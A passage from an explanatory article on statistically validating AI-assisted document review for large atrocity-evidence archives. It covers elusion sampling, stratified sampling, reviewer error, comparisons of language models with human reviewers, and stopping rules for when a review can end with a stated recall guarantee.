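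If there are too many flagged items to read, the team can sample them as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a tool that flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 300 discards contains no relevant sentences, which shows that at most 853 remain among the 70,000 discarded. A sample of 500 flagged sentences contains 100 relevant ones, which shows that the tool flagged at least 4,983. Each bound has an error rate of 2.5%, so both hold at least 95% of the time and together support a recall of at least 85%.

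### Why rare items make the check expensive

Combining the rule of three with the definition of recall shows what determines the cost. To support a recall of *R* with a clean sample, the team must read about:

3 × (items discarded ÷ items found) × R ÷ (1 − R)

The size of the archive matters less than the number of discards per relevant item found, which was about 594 in the million-item example. If the investigators had found 16,000 relevant items instead of 1,600 among the flagged items, a sample of about 3,400 discards with no relevant items in it would have supported 95% recall.

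ACEDS makes the same point with a sample that contains some misses. A team randomly samples 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and finds five relevant ones, which implies that the review missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall would be between 91% and 99% if the review had found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it had found 4,000.

The required sample becomes impractically large for a single investigation within an archive the size of the Myanmar mechanism's. Suppose a tool discards 25 million items and investigators find 500 relevant ones among those it flags. To support a claim of 95% recall, they would need to review a sample of more than 2.5 million discards and find no relevant items, which would take ten reviewers about four years.

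Sampling the whole collection is even less efficient. Dimm explains that a recall estimate with a margin of five points needs about 400 random *relevant* items, so the number of items to read is 400 divided by prevalence. That is 40,000 items at 1% prevalence and 250,000 at 0.16%, the lowest prevalence possible in the million-item example. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the usual mistake of reading 385 documents when the calculation requires 385 relevant ones. Dimm's method reduces the reading by testing in stages. In his version for a recall of about 75%, the team accepts the review if the tool had caught at least 24 of the first 25 relevant items, and rejects it if the tool had caught 14 or fewer. Otherwise the team keeps reading, up to 400 relevant items. Even finding 25 relevant items would mean reading about 16,000 items at 0.16% prevalence.

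Legal teams have often ignored this arithmetic and used a sample of about 2,400 regardless of the collection, as the plan in *Da Silva Moore* did. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to that number an "odd fixation". A margin of two percentage points on 950,000 discards is 19,000 items, twelve times as many as the investigators found in the example. The actual margin is narrower when the sample contains few relevant items, but nobody can calculate it until they have read the sample.

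### Dividing the discard set by score

In stratified sampling, the team divides the discard set into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. It then scales each sample's result up to its whole stratum and adds the results, as the Broiler Chicken procedure does with its three groups. Webber notes that this improves accuracy when prevalence differs between strata, and that reading more items from strata where relevant and irrelevant items are more evenly mixed improves it further.

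The tool's own scores are an obvious way to divide the discards. Suppose the 950,000 discards include 50,000 that scored just below the cut-off, and the team reads 750 of these and 750 of the rest:

| Stratum | Size | Sample | Relevant in sample | Items each one stands for | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 50,000 | 750 | 9 | 67 | 600 |
| All lower scores | 900,000 | 750 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |

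The estimate is 600 missed items and a recall of 73%. A simple random sample of 1,500 from the same discard set would contain about one missed item on average. It would contain none about 39% of the time, and the best estimate of recall would then be 100%.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain in a simulation of a text classifier with 95% recall. The simulation divided the texts into ten strata by score and sampled 60 from each. The standard deviation of the recall estimates was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for simple random sampling.

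Because the team samples far more heavily just below the cut-off, it has to weight the results. An item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so each item here has a weight of 67 in the upper stratum and 1,200 in the lower one. Without the weights, the team would apply the sample's overall rate of 0.6% (nine relevant items in 1,500) to all 950,000 discards and estimate that it had missed 5,700 items, almost ten times the correct estimate. e-Discovery Team warns against the same mistake, explaining that a rate of 1% in an enriched group of 10,000 documents means about 100 misses in that group but can't be used to estimate misses in the other 90,000.

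Weighting works only for items that had some chance of selection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, used a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm. It describes a validation sample with extra reports from the range where the model was unsure, with each report weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample came only from reports that had passed a first-stage search, so weighting could not show what that search had missed.

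Very unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the 1,500 readings in the table are equivalent to about 830 equally weighted ones. This loss is worth accepting if most misses are near the cut-off, but if they are spread evenly, a simple random sample would have been better.

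Stratifying by score improves the estimate much more than the guarantee, because moving readers towards the likely misses leaves the rest of the discard set less well checked. In the table, the sample from the lower stratum contained no relevant items, but it covered only 750 items, so that stratum could still hold thousands of relevant ones. Combining exact bounds for the two strata, with an error rate of 2.5% for each, gives a maximum of about 5,550 missed items and a supported recall of only 22%. A simple random sample of the same size with one relevant item would support 35%.

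A tool can give a very low score to an important item, such as a duty roster that could clear an officer or a page whose scan is unreadable. e-Discovery Team suggests that a team could sometimes leave the lowest-ranked documents out of the sample, perhaps the bottom 10% or 25%, because errors there are so unlikely. This may be reasonable in a commercial dispute, but in an atrocity archive it would remove the only check on the important items the tool scored lowest. An investigating body that wants a guarantee should draw most of its sample from the large, low-scoring part of the discard set.

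### Dividing it by source or language

Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most civil cases, and would reserve stratified sampling for high-stakes cases in which error patterns may differ between groups. An archive with several languages, handwritten registers and phone videos fits that description. A random sample of the whole archive can easily contain no missed items even if the tool fails on one kind of material.

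Suppose 20,000 of the 950,000 discards are in a language that the translation software handles badly. A simple random sample of 1,500 discards would include about 32 of them. Even if all 32 were irrelevant, the upper bound on elusion in that language would be about 9%, so the tool could have missed as many as 1,800 relevant items there. The team could lower that limit to about 200 by reading only 300 more items, sampled separately from that language, if none of them were relevant.

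The team should define such groups before it reads the sample, choosing groups on which the tool is likely to behave differently. Each additional group needs its own sample and, if all the bounds are to hold together, a smaller error rate for each. By the rule of three, checking twenty languages separately to a bound of 1% each would take about 6,000 readings. Making all twenty bounds hold together with 95% confidence would take about 12,000.

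When the documents investigators fear missing are very rare, Grossman and Cormack recommend targeted searches of the discard set alongside the random sample. They compare this to auditors picking particular accounts to examine. Investigators might search for an officer's name with its alternative spellings, a unit number or the format of a transfer order. A targeted search can find a page that a random sample would almost certainly miss, and that page may show that the tool has overlooked a whole class of documents. But investigators cannot use the results to calculate an upper bound on how many relevant documents remain, because they chose where to look.

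## How do reviewer errors hide misses, and are language models more accurate?

A relevant item can also be missed after the software has scored it correctly, if a reviewer marks it as not relevant. As the Broiler Chicken calculation showed, a sample of the unread items can't detect such mistakes.

Suppose the software gives a high score to the transfer order from the Syrian hard drive, but a tired reviewer mistakes it for routine transport paperwork and labels it not relevant. That label removes the order from both the results and the pool used for elusion sampling. Relativity, for example, calculates elusion only over unlabelled documents that the software predicts are not relevant.

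In continuous active learning, one such mistake can lead to others. The software treats the label as correct and learns to score similar pages lower, so more transfer orders may end up in the discard set. An elusion sample could include one of them, but if the person reading the sample misunderstands transfer orders in the same way, the page will count as a correct discard.

### One review, two recall figures

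Douglas Forrest's article for ACEDS shows how large the effect can be, using an invented review of five million documents. Reviewers have read one million of them, and the validation samples are the same size as in the Broiler Chicken order:

| Group | Size | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
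| Marked not relevant by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the unread documents has to accept that the 250,000 documents the reviewers marked relevant are all relevant. It calculates recall as 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%, which many courts would find adequate. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

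Almost all of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers read and rejected. Removing the 25,000 documents they wrongly marked relevant would lower the estimate only from 76% to 74%. The software did well, sending reviewers 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents (87%), but the reviewers recognised only 43% of those.

### How much people miss

Real reviewers have done worse than those in Forrest's illustrative example. In a 2011 study, Grossman and Cormack estimated that human reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59%. They also cite a 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat and colleagues in which average recall was 50%.

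Such rates would change the conclusions of the previous section's million-item example, in which investigators read 50,000 flagged items and found 1,600 relevant ones. If they recognised only 59% of the relevant items they read, they rejected about 1,100 others. Recall could then be no higher than 59%, even if the discard set contained nothing relevant, and the clean sample of 34,000 discards would no longer support a claim of 95% recall. Detecting the problem would take little work, because someone rereading a random sample of 500 rejected items would find about 11 relevant ones, if they recognised them.

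The best-documented recent test of reviewers comes from a lawsuit in Ireland, in which the administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion. The collection held more than 300 million documents. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes a testing programme with a budget of about €3 million. Experienced barristers, working in pairs at commercial rates, reviewed documents in ten broad categories. They used a system built by Grossman and Cormack and a leading commercial product, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's.

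For the commercial product, the team estimated recall from samples of all the groups of documents and also from the unread documents alone. It ran the unread-only test twice, once with the barristers who had done the review and once with a different pair. Results of every test are available for six categories:

| Category | All groups sampled | Unread only, same reviewers | Unread only, different reviewers |
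|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

With the same reviewers, the unread-only test gave the higher recall in five of the six categories, by up to 32 percentage points. Forrest reports gaps of 16 to 36 points from another 2024 paper on the same tests, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by Tom O'Halloran and colleagues, which covers a subset of 169,000 documents. For what appears to be category 3, Forrest reports a gap of 20 points (69% and 89%), while Harbison and colleagues report a gap of one. Forrest also leaves out category 4, where the unread-only test gave the lower figure.

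The unread-only results were erratic and usually too high. In category 9, changing the readers moved recall from 91% to 40%. In category 6, which is missing from the table because nobody sampled all the groups, the two pairs of readers got 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to a vague definition of relevance, which let the readers justify rejecting almost every document in the sample. They think that readers of such samples, consciously or not, apply a stricter standard than in the main review because each relevant document they find lowers the reported recall.

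Grossman and Cormack helped write both papers, and their own system had the higher recall in all six categories. They have an interest in the comparison between the products. That interest matters less for the comparison between testing methods, because both methods were applied to the same commercial product.

### Why good reviewers disagree

The barristers had the same briefings and written criteria, but some gradually adopted their own idea of relevance. Four reviewed category 5 in parallel, at similar speeds. In their 35th batches, they marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents relevant. The barrister who marked 100% kept finding many relevant documents long after the others had run out. Harbison and colleagues found that any reviewer's judgment could drift like this, in any category and with either system.

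To detect this drift, the team gave each barrister 10% of their partner's documents. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97%. The overlap revealed the drift quickly but didn't stop it. In the two categories where pairs agreed least, the team also had more senior solicitors check the shared documents. The solicitors disagreed with both barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

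Many of the disagreements were large. In a separate test covering three categories, pairs of barristers graded about 7,200 documents on a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "strongly agree". For 241 (3%), one barrister chose the top grade and the other the bottom. In a criminal investigation, such a document might identify a commander.

In the Irish work, the commercial product put some low-scoring documents in the queue to help it learn where relevance ended. Harbison and colleagues thought this made reviewers more likely to lose track of the criteria. Mixing in such documents is also a way to find types of evidence that the software has missed, so an investigating team may have to accept some loss of consistency. A companion paper, summarised in eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024), found that reviewers became slower and less consistent as the number of categories grew.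 Analysts who must decide whether an item concerns the crime, its context or the perpetrator's role may do better if somebody else has first decided whether it is relevant.

### Reading again, blind

The usual way to measure reviewer error is blinded re-review of accepted, rejected and unread items, as in the Broiler Chicken order. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels it is based on are independent of the review being tested. It proposes building the blinded labelling into the review instead of adding it at the end.

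The expert who re-reads the items also makes mistakes, and where relevant items are rare, even a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Suppose an expert reads the 1,500 discards from the million-item example, none of which is relevant, and wrongly marks 1% of them relevant. Each of those 15 items represents about 630 in the discard set, so the team would estimate that it had missed about 9,500 relevant items and that recall was only 14%.

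A second expert could reread the 15 items and correct the mistakes. But if the second expert rereads only items marked relevant, the corrections can only raise recall. The second expert should also reread a random share of the items the first expert rejected, without knowing how the first expert marked each item.

### The Redgrave comparison

The newest large comparison of people with a language model is *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a June 2026 working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave LLP, an American law firm. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. Mentioning opioid sales was not enough to make a document relevant; it had to contain evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded US rules on marketing and controlled substances.

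One review used aiR for Review, Relativity's language model product. In the other, a team of 24 people worked with Relativity's active learning software. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) explains that Cimplifi, a discovery services company, supplied the reviewers and didn't tell them they were part of a study. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results, and marked 73 relevant. Robert Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives the main figures:

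| | Language model | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of what the workflow rejected | 1% | 3% |
| Working hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The recall figures imply that the model found 64 of the expert's 73 relevant documents and the team found 47. With so few documents, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 78% to 94% for the model and 52% to 75% for the team, but they don't overlap.

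The active learning software had reported a recall of 100% because a sample of its discards contained no relevant documents. The Redgrave paper, as quoted by ACEDS, calls this "an accurate statement about the discards". That slightly overstates the evidence, since a clean sample shows only that elusion is probably below some limit. But the paper's main explanation is sound. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, it was dropped from the results, and the software learned from the wrong label. The paper therefore attributes the 64% to the whole process, including the reviewers and their quality control, and not to the algorithm alone.

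The expert in Redgrave's test may have missed relevant documents himself. After his blind reading, he looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the model had flagged, this time with the model's reasons and quotations, and changed ten of them to relevant. Neil Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for Legal IT Insider, points out that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, about the same rate as the model. The expert also moved six more documents to "borderline", according to Cameron. No second expert checked the changes, so we can't know whether he was correcting real mistakes or was just swayed by the model's reasons.

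If all ten changes were right, the model's recall would rise slightly, to 89%, and the team's would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten documents the team had found. But this recheck could only raise the model's recall, because it covered only documents the model had flagged. The expert and the model had both rejected about 770 others. If eight of those were relevant, the model's recall would be 81%.

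In a post on Relativity's blog, Keeling calls the study independent but doesn't say who paid for it. Relativity owns both products, and Redgrave both supervised the human team and ran the model. The study is still good evidence that this model beat this team, but it is weaker evidence that the model would beat other teams, particularly investigators who have worked on one conflict for years.

### What a recall of 96% can cost

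An earlier and more striking result came from companies that make and sell such tools. In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani, Yang and colleagues at Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data tested a prototype in a live American lawsuit. They turned the human reviewers' written instructions into a prompt for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and compared its results with those of the contract lawyers doing the review. The lawyers had 55% recall and 91% precision, and GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision.

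Much of that difference in recall arises because GPT-4 marked far more documents relevant than the lawyers did. The paper's counts imply that it marked about 72% of them, compared with 27% for the lawyers. Choosing 72% of the documents at random would, on average, also give a recall of 72%. GPT-4 did considerably better than chance, but it also flagged about half of the irrelevant documents. Reviewers could tolerate that because around 45% of the collection was relevant. In an archive where almost nothing is relevant, a tool with that error rate would leave investigators about half of the archive to read.

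The model in the Redgrave study flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents in the sample, compared with the team's 8%. If it performed the same way on the Myanmar mechanism's 28 million items, it would flag more than 4.7 million irrelevant ones. Ten reviewers each reading 300 items a day would need about seven years to get through them.

The contract lawyers' 55% recall is also less certain than it looks. Senior lawyers on the case decided which of 547 documents were truly relevant, and they could see both the contract lawyers' decisions and GPT-4's output, including its reasons. They reviewed 90 documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had flagged, and agreed with GPT-4 on 38. Each of those 38 represents about 610 documents in the collection, and together they account for nearly all of the contract lawyers' estimated misses. If GPT-4's explanations had wrongly persuaded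 the senior lawyers in ten of those 38 cases, the contract lawyers' recall would be 62%, while GPT-4's would still be 96%.

Omrani and colleagues defend this arrangement because senior lawyers have the final say on disagreements in practice. It is a reasonable way to run a lawsuit, but the Redgrave design is a better test of accuracy because its expert labelled every document before seeing the model's output.

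### Failures particular to language models

In a National Law Review article, Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron question whether language models make elaborate validation unnecessary. They ask whether document review is similar enough to the tasks these models have done well on. Several features of the models give reason for caution.

The results depend on the wording of the instructions. *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025), a case study by the discovery services company HaystackID, found that refining the prompt early left fewer documents that aiR for Review had trouble classifying. It also found that the product's different modes favoured different measures, so the choice of mode partly determines how much the tool will miss. More detail in the prompt isn't always better. Omrani and colleagues removed the sections on legal privilege and personal data from their instructions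 because they expected irrelevant text, which people can easily ignore, to harm the model's judgement. Tara Emory's *Case Study* (2025) describes a protocol for finding out where aiR for Review does well or badly, as a basis for combining it with other methods.

A new version of a model can miss more than the old one. Omrani and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-4 Turbo with the same prompting method. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell from 96% to 89%. By the paper's counts, the estimated number of missed documents rose from about 1,900 to 5,400. Of the documents that the contract lawyers had marked as key, GPT-4 rejected 5% and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 16%. For each model, the senior lawyers thought that somewhat under half of these rejections they checked were wrong.

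Relativity's product guide, *aiR for Review*, names another model, GPT-4 Omni. Much stronger models have come out since and may well miss fewer items. But an investigating body can't assume that an upgrade preserves the recall it measured before, and if the supplier changes the model without notice, the body may not know to test again.

Models also assess each item separately. Omrani and colleagues say their method works only if a document's own content shows whether it is relevant. The duty roster that could clear an officer does not meet this condition, because its relevance is clear only to someone who knows the date on the transfer order. A human reviewer who read the order last week might make the connection. The prototype used the same prompt throughout and did not adapt as the review went on, although a team could add new names and dates to the prompt.

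When a model produces no usable answer, the software around it still has to handle the item. Omrani and colleagues had GPT-4 assign a specific score to documents with too little information to judge, and counted that score as "not relevant". They also noticed only later that some requests to GPT-4 had failed. The failures were few and seemed unrelated to the documents' content, so they probably had little effect on the results.

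In an atrocity archive, whether the AI fails to process an item could easily depend on the item's content. Commercial AI services block or refuse some violent and sexual material, so they are more likely to refuse a photograph of a tortured prisoner than a marketing email. If the software records a refusal as a low score, it will discard some of the most important evidence in the archive. A team can prevent this by counting refusals and errors separately and sending those items to a person.

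Results are also likely to vary by language, because models generally do worse in languages for which they had little training text. Omrani and colleagues warn that a biased model could miss incriminating or exonerating information about people because of how their group uses language. The documents in all these tests came from American or Irish litigation, so the results are weak evidence of how well models would handle Burmese messages or handwritten Arabic registers.

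### Models as checkers

A team that can't afford expert readers may want a second model to label the validation sample. The second model's error rate matters less than whether it gets the same items wrong as the first model.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant items and the first model finds 880 of them, a recall of 88%. Suppose also that a second model labels the whole collection to estimate that recall, and never marks an irrelevant item relevant. If the second model recognises 88% of the relevant items, both among those the first model found and among those it missed, the estimate will be correct, because the second model's errors shrink both groups by the same proportion. If it recognises everything the first model found but only half of the 120 misses, the estimate will be 880 ÷ 940, or 94%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first model, the estimate will be 100%.

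The same arithmetic applies to human experts, who may also overlook documents that other reviewers found difficult. But two versions of one model, or one model with two prompts, have far more in common than two people do. They may both fail on a regional dialect or a bad scan, and the team wouldn't notice the error because the two outputs agreed.

People and models seem to make different mistakes. In the lawsuit that Omrani and colleagues studied, the contract lawyers had caught almost half of the relevant documents that GPT-4 missed. This suggests that a person reading the documents a model has discarded will recognise some misses that a similar model would repeat. This advantage shrinks when the person sees the model's reasoning first, as the expert's changed decisions in the Redgrave study may show.

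A second model can still help search the discard set. If it flags a document that an investigator confirms is relevant, the team has found a miss, whatever the two models have in common. But as with any targeted search, the results can't put an upper bound on how many relevant documents remain.

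## When can a review stop with a stated guarantee?

A team working down a ranked queue can use a stopping rule to decide when to leave the rest unread. Heuristic rules rely on a general pattern, usually that relevant items become scarce towards the end of a good review. Certifying rules use a random sample to support a claim such as "recall is at least 80%", with a stated chance of error. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) draws this distinction and reports that, with one narrow exception, the certifying rules others had proposed for continuous active learning did not provide the guarantee claimed for them.

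Most tests of stopping rules use systematic reviews, in which scientists screen thousands of abstracts to find every study on a question. People have already read every abstract in the test collections, so researchers can replay a review and count the relevant studies a rule would have missed.

### Stopping when little turns up

The most familiar heuristic stops the review when recent batches contain few relevant items. If one item in 50 in the latest batch is relevant, the team will have to read about 50 more to find the next one, and may decide that this is too many. The Uber protocol included such a rule, but only to trigger a validation test. Other teams stop after a fixed run of irrelevant items, or at the "knee", where the curve of relevant items found against items read bends from steep to flat.

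None of these signals measures recall. A batch with few relevant items may mean that few remain, or that the software can't recognise the ones that do.

*Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods on 223 simulated reviews of 81 collections. Stopping after a run of irrelevant records gave an average recall of about 35%. Stopping at the knee averaged 90%, but in the worst tenth of cases recall was 36% or lower. These figures include settings that a careful team would avoid, but the researchers could not derive a rule of thumb for choosing safe settings in advance.

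They also noticed that relevant records often stopped appearing for a while and then reappeared. They attribute this to the ranking model exhausting one cluster of similar records before finding the next. An archive from several security agencies could easily produce the same pattern. The software might find every transfer order from one agency, then go through thousands of irrelevant pages before reaching another agency's orders, which were typed on a different form.

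Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations on five collections and found gaps between relevant studies as long as 61% of the collection. They also describe a published review that stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, leaving about 32,500 of its 35,353 records unread. When the reviewers checked the reference lists of their included studies, they found additional relevant records among the unread ones.

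Another heuristic is to estimate the number of relevant items in advance and stop once the team has found that many. If five of 100 random items from a collection of 10,000 are relevant, the team would stop at 500. But five in 100 is compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,130 relevant items in the collection. In simulations by Kempny and colleagues, this rule worked in only 2% of runs. In 58% the team would have stopped too early, and in about 40% it would have kept looking for studies that did not exist.

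Readers of a finished review often can't tell which stopping rule it used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records automatically, and 57 of them did not state their stopping criteria.

### Why testing until the review passes is misleading

Lewis and colleagues prove that a stopping method they describe as widely used is biased. In this method, the team labels a random sample in advance, checks after each batch what share of the sample's relevant items the review has reached, and stops as soon as that share equals the recall target.

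If the sample contains ten relevant items and the target is 80% recall, the review stops when it reaches the eighth. True recall then averages 8/11, or 73%, and is below 80% in about 68% of reviews. This happens because the share of the sample's relevant items found so far fluctuates around true recall, and the team stops the first time that share reaches 80%, often when it happens to be above true recall. With 100 relevant items in the sample, average recall is 79%, but 56% of reviews still stop short of the target.

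Some teams sample the unread items, resume the review if they find a relevant one, and later sample again. This repeated testing introduces bias even if each sample is fresh, because each new test gives an inadequate review another chance to pass.

A team can allow for this by fixing the number of tests in advance and dividing the 5% among them. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a single test needs a clean sample of 299 discards to put elusion below 1%, but if the team plans ten tests, each needs 528. Each new version of the tool still needs a fresh sample, even if its designers learned nothing from the old sample except that the last version failed.

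Another method for choosing among several cut-off scores requires less labelling. The team lists the cut-offs and sets a limit on missed items before looking at any test labels. It starts with the cut-off that sends the most items to reviewers, tests each in turn at the full 5%, stops at the first failure, and uses the last cut-off that passed. This is valid because each stricter cut-off discards everything the previous one did and more, so once one cut-off exceeds the limit, all later ones do too. The team can therefore approve an inadequate cut-off only if the first inadequate one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

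### The binomial stopping rule

Lewis and colleagues solve the repeated-checking problem by deciding in advance how many of the sampled items the review must reach. Their rule has four steps:

1. Draw items at random from the whole collection and have experts label them. The sample must contain *r* relevant items.
2. Choose a recall target *t*. Find the smallest number *j* for which P(Binomial(*r*, *t*) ≥ *j*) ≤ 5%. Binomial(*r*, *t*) is the number of successes in *r* independent trials, each with a probability *t* of success.
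3. Run the review in any order, without using the sample to guide it, and count how many of the *r* items it has reached.
4. Stop when it reaches the *j*th.

This works because, if all the relevant items are lined up in the order the review would reach them, the review achieves its recall target at a fixed point in that line. Each randomly sampled item has a probability of about *t* of coming before that point. The review can stop too early only if at least *j* of the *r* sampled items come before it, and the team chose *j* so that this happens in at most 5% of samples. How often the team checks makes no difference, because the sample was drawn only once.

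The strictest version requires the review to reach all *r* items. The probability in step 2 is then *t*ʳ. For a target of 80%, 0.8¹³ is 5.5% and 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%, so 14 relevant items are enough. When relevant items are rare, even a small number of them requires a lot of reading. The table assumes that one item in a thousand is relevant and that ten reviewers each read 300 items a day:

| Recall target | Relevant items needed | Random items to read | Working days |
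|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 10 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 100 |

This takes about as much reading as sampling the discards. In the earlier million-item example, at least 0.16% of the items were relevant, so finding 59 relevant ones in a random sample would take up to about 37,000 readings, compared with 34,000 for the clean sample of discards. Unlike sampling the discards, the binomial rule lets the team check its progress throughout the review. Neither method is practical if only one item in 50,000 is relevant. Finding even the 14 relevant items needed for an 80% target would then take about 700,000 readings, or about 233 working days for the ten reviewers.

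### Larger samples and earlier stopping

A review that has to reach every sampled item usually goes well past its target, because one awkward item near the bottom of the ranking can keep it going. Larger samples allow a few items to remain unreached. For a target of 80%, Lewis and colleagues give these values of *r* and *j*, from which the average recall at the stopping point follows:

| Relevant items in sample (*r*) | Items the review must reach (*j*) | Average recall when it stops |
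|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Intermediate sizes can be a bad choice. With 21 relevant items, the review must still reach all of them, so the team has to draw a larger sample and also read further.

For one topic in the experiments, the worst of 100 reviews took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 items as with a sample of 30. But for a topic with only about one relevant document in 410, the smallest sample took the least work, because relevant documents were hard to find by random sampling and the software ranked them well. A litigant may want to hand over no more than it must, whereas investigators would welcome the extra relevant items from a longer review and lose only time. A small sample may therefore suit investigators when the topic is rare and the software ranks it well.

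In the simulations by Repke and colleagues, 1% of reviews using the binomial rule with an 80% recall target missed the target. The reviews reached 97% recall on average, and screened 42% of the records that remained after they met the target. The 42% excludes the random sample.

A rival rule from *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) did better, with no reviews below the target and 23% extra reading. The version in the simulations treats the latest stretch of ranked records as if the team had drawn them at random from the unread ones. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few relevant records if recall were still below the target. A working ranking puts more relevant records in that stretch than a random draw would, so the calculation is normally cautious. This reasoning fails if the software ranks one kind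 of relevant item below everything else, perhaps because the scans are unreadable, so *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* treats the calculation as a heuristic. The original proposal adds a random sample of the unread records to verify the result.

Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the simulation study. More importantly, the study left out collections in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant, and its largest collection had about 13,000 records. Its results therefore can't show that the calculation is safe in an archive of millions of records where one in a thousand is relevant.

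### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a cut-off that keeps the average miss rate below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The team needs *n* labelled examples that resemble the cases to come. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the loss on every example, a number from 0 to 1. It then chooses the strictest cut-off that satisfies:

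(total loss on the examples + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. If that case comes from the same population as the examples, its expected loss is at most α.

Suppose each example is a relevant item, and the loss is 1 if the cut-off would discard it. With 19 examples and a limit of 5%, the cut-off must keep all of them, because (0 + 1) ÷ 20 is already 5%. If the cut-off is the lowest score among 19 random relevant items, a twentieth random relevant item has one chance in 20 of scoring lower.

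The binomial rule needs 59 relevant items for a 95% recall target. The difference comes from what the two methods promise:

| Recall target | Items needed for average recall at the target | Chance that recall is below the target | Items needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 41% | 14 |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 37% | 299 |

The conformal guarantee is an average over many hypothetical sets of examples. A team with one archive and one set of 19 examples has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of the relevant items, and a 14% chance of missing more than 10%. At 95% confidence, the team can claim only that recall is at least 85%. More examples make large shortfalls rarer, but nearly half of all calibrations can still fall slightly below the target.

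An institution that handles hundreds of investigations could treat each one as a single example, with the share of relevant items missed as the loss. It would need at least 19 completed investigations to set a limit of 5%, even if the tool had missed nothing in any of them. The limit would apply to the average miss rate for the next investigation, provided that it resembled the earlier ones. The tool could still miss half the relevant items in one investigation and none in the others.

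Experiments suggest that the method works when the new cases resemble the examples. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) tested three versions of a tumour-detection model, and all three kept the average share of tumour they missed at the target level. The version it proposed also wrongly flagged 23–42% less healthy tissue.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) used the method to decide which AI-written citations people should check. With 25 calibration examples and a 90% target, the conformal cut-off caught 92% of the bad citations, while a cut-off set without the correction caught 85%. But the guarantee held only for cases like those in the calibration set. Recalibrating on bad citations from the setting where the tool was in use restored the guarantee but required more human checking. For an investigating body, a cut-off calibrated on typed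 Arabic orders therefore comes with no guarantee for Burmese phone messages.

### Cut-offs for language models

A language model can label a whole collection in one run, so there may be no review queue in which to choose a stopping point. Instead, the team chooses the minimum score at which a person will read an item. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a screening tool in which the user sets this cut-off with a slider and sees how many records each setting would include and exclude. This preview shows the workload, but not how many relevant records the cut-off would exclude.

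*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that language models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Models that found nearly all the relevant studies were often among the worst calibrated. A team therefore can't assume that only 5% of the items a model gives a relevance score of 0.05 are relevant.

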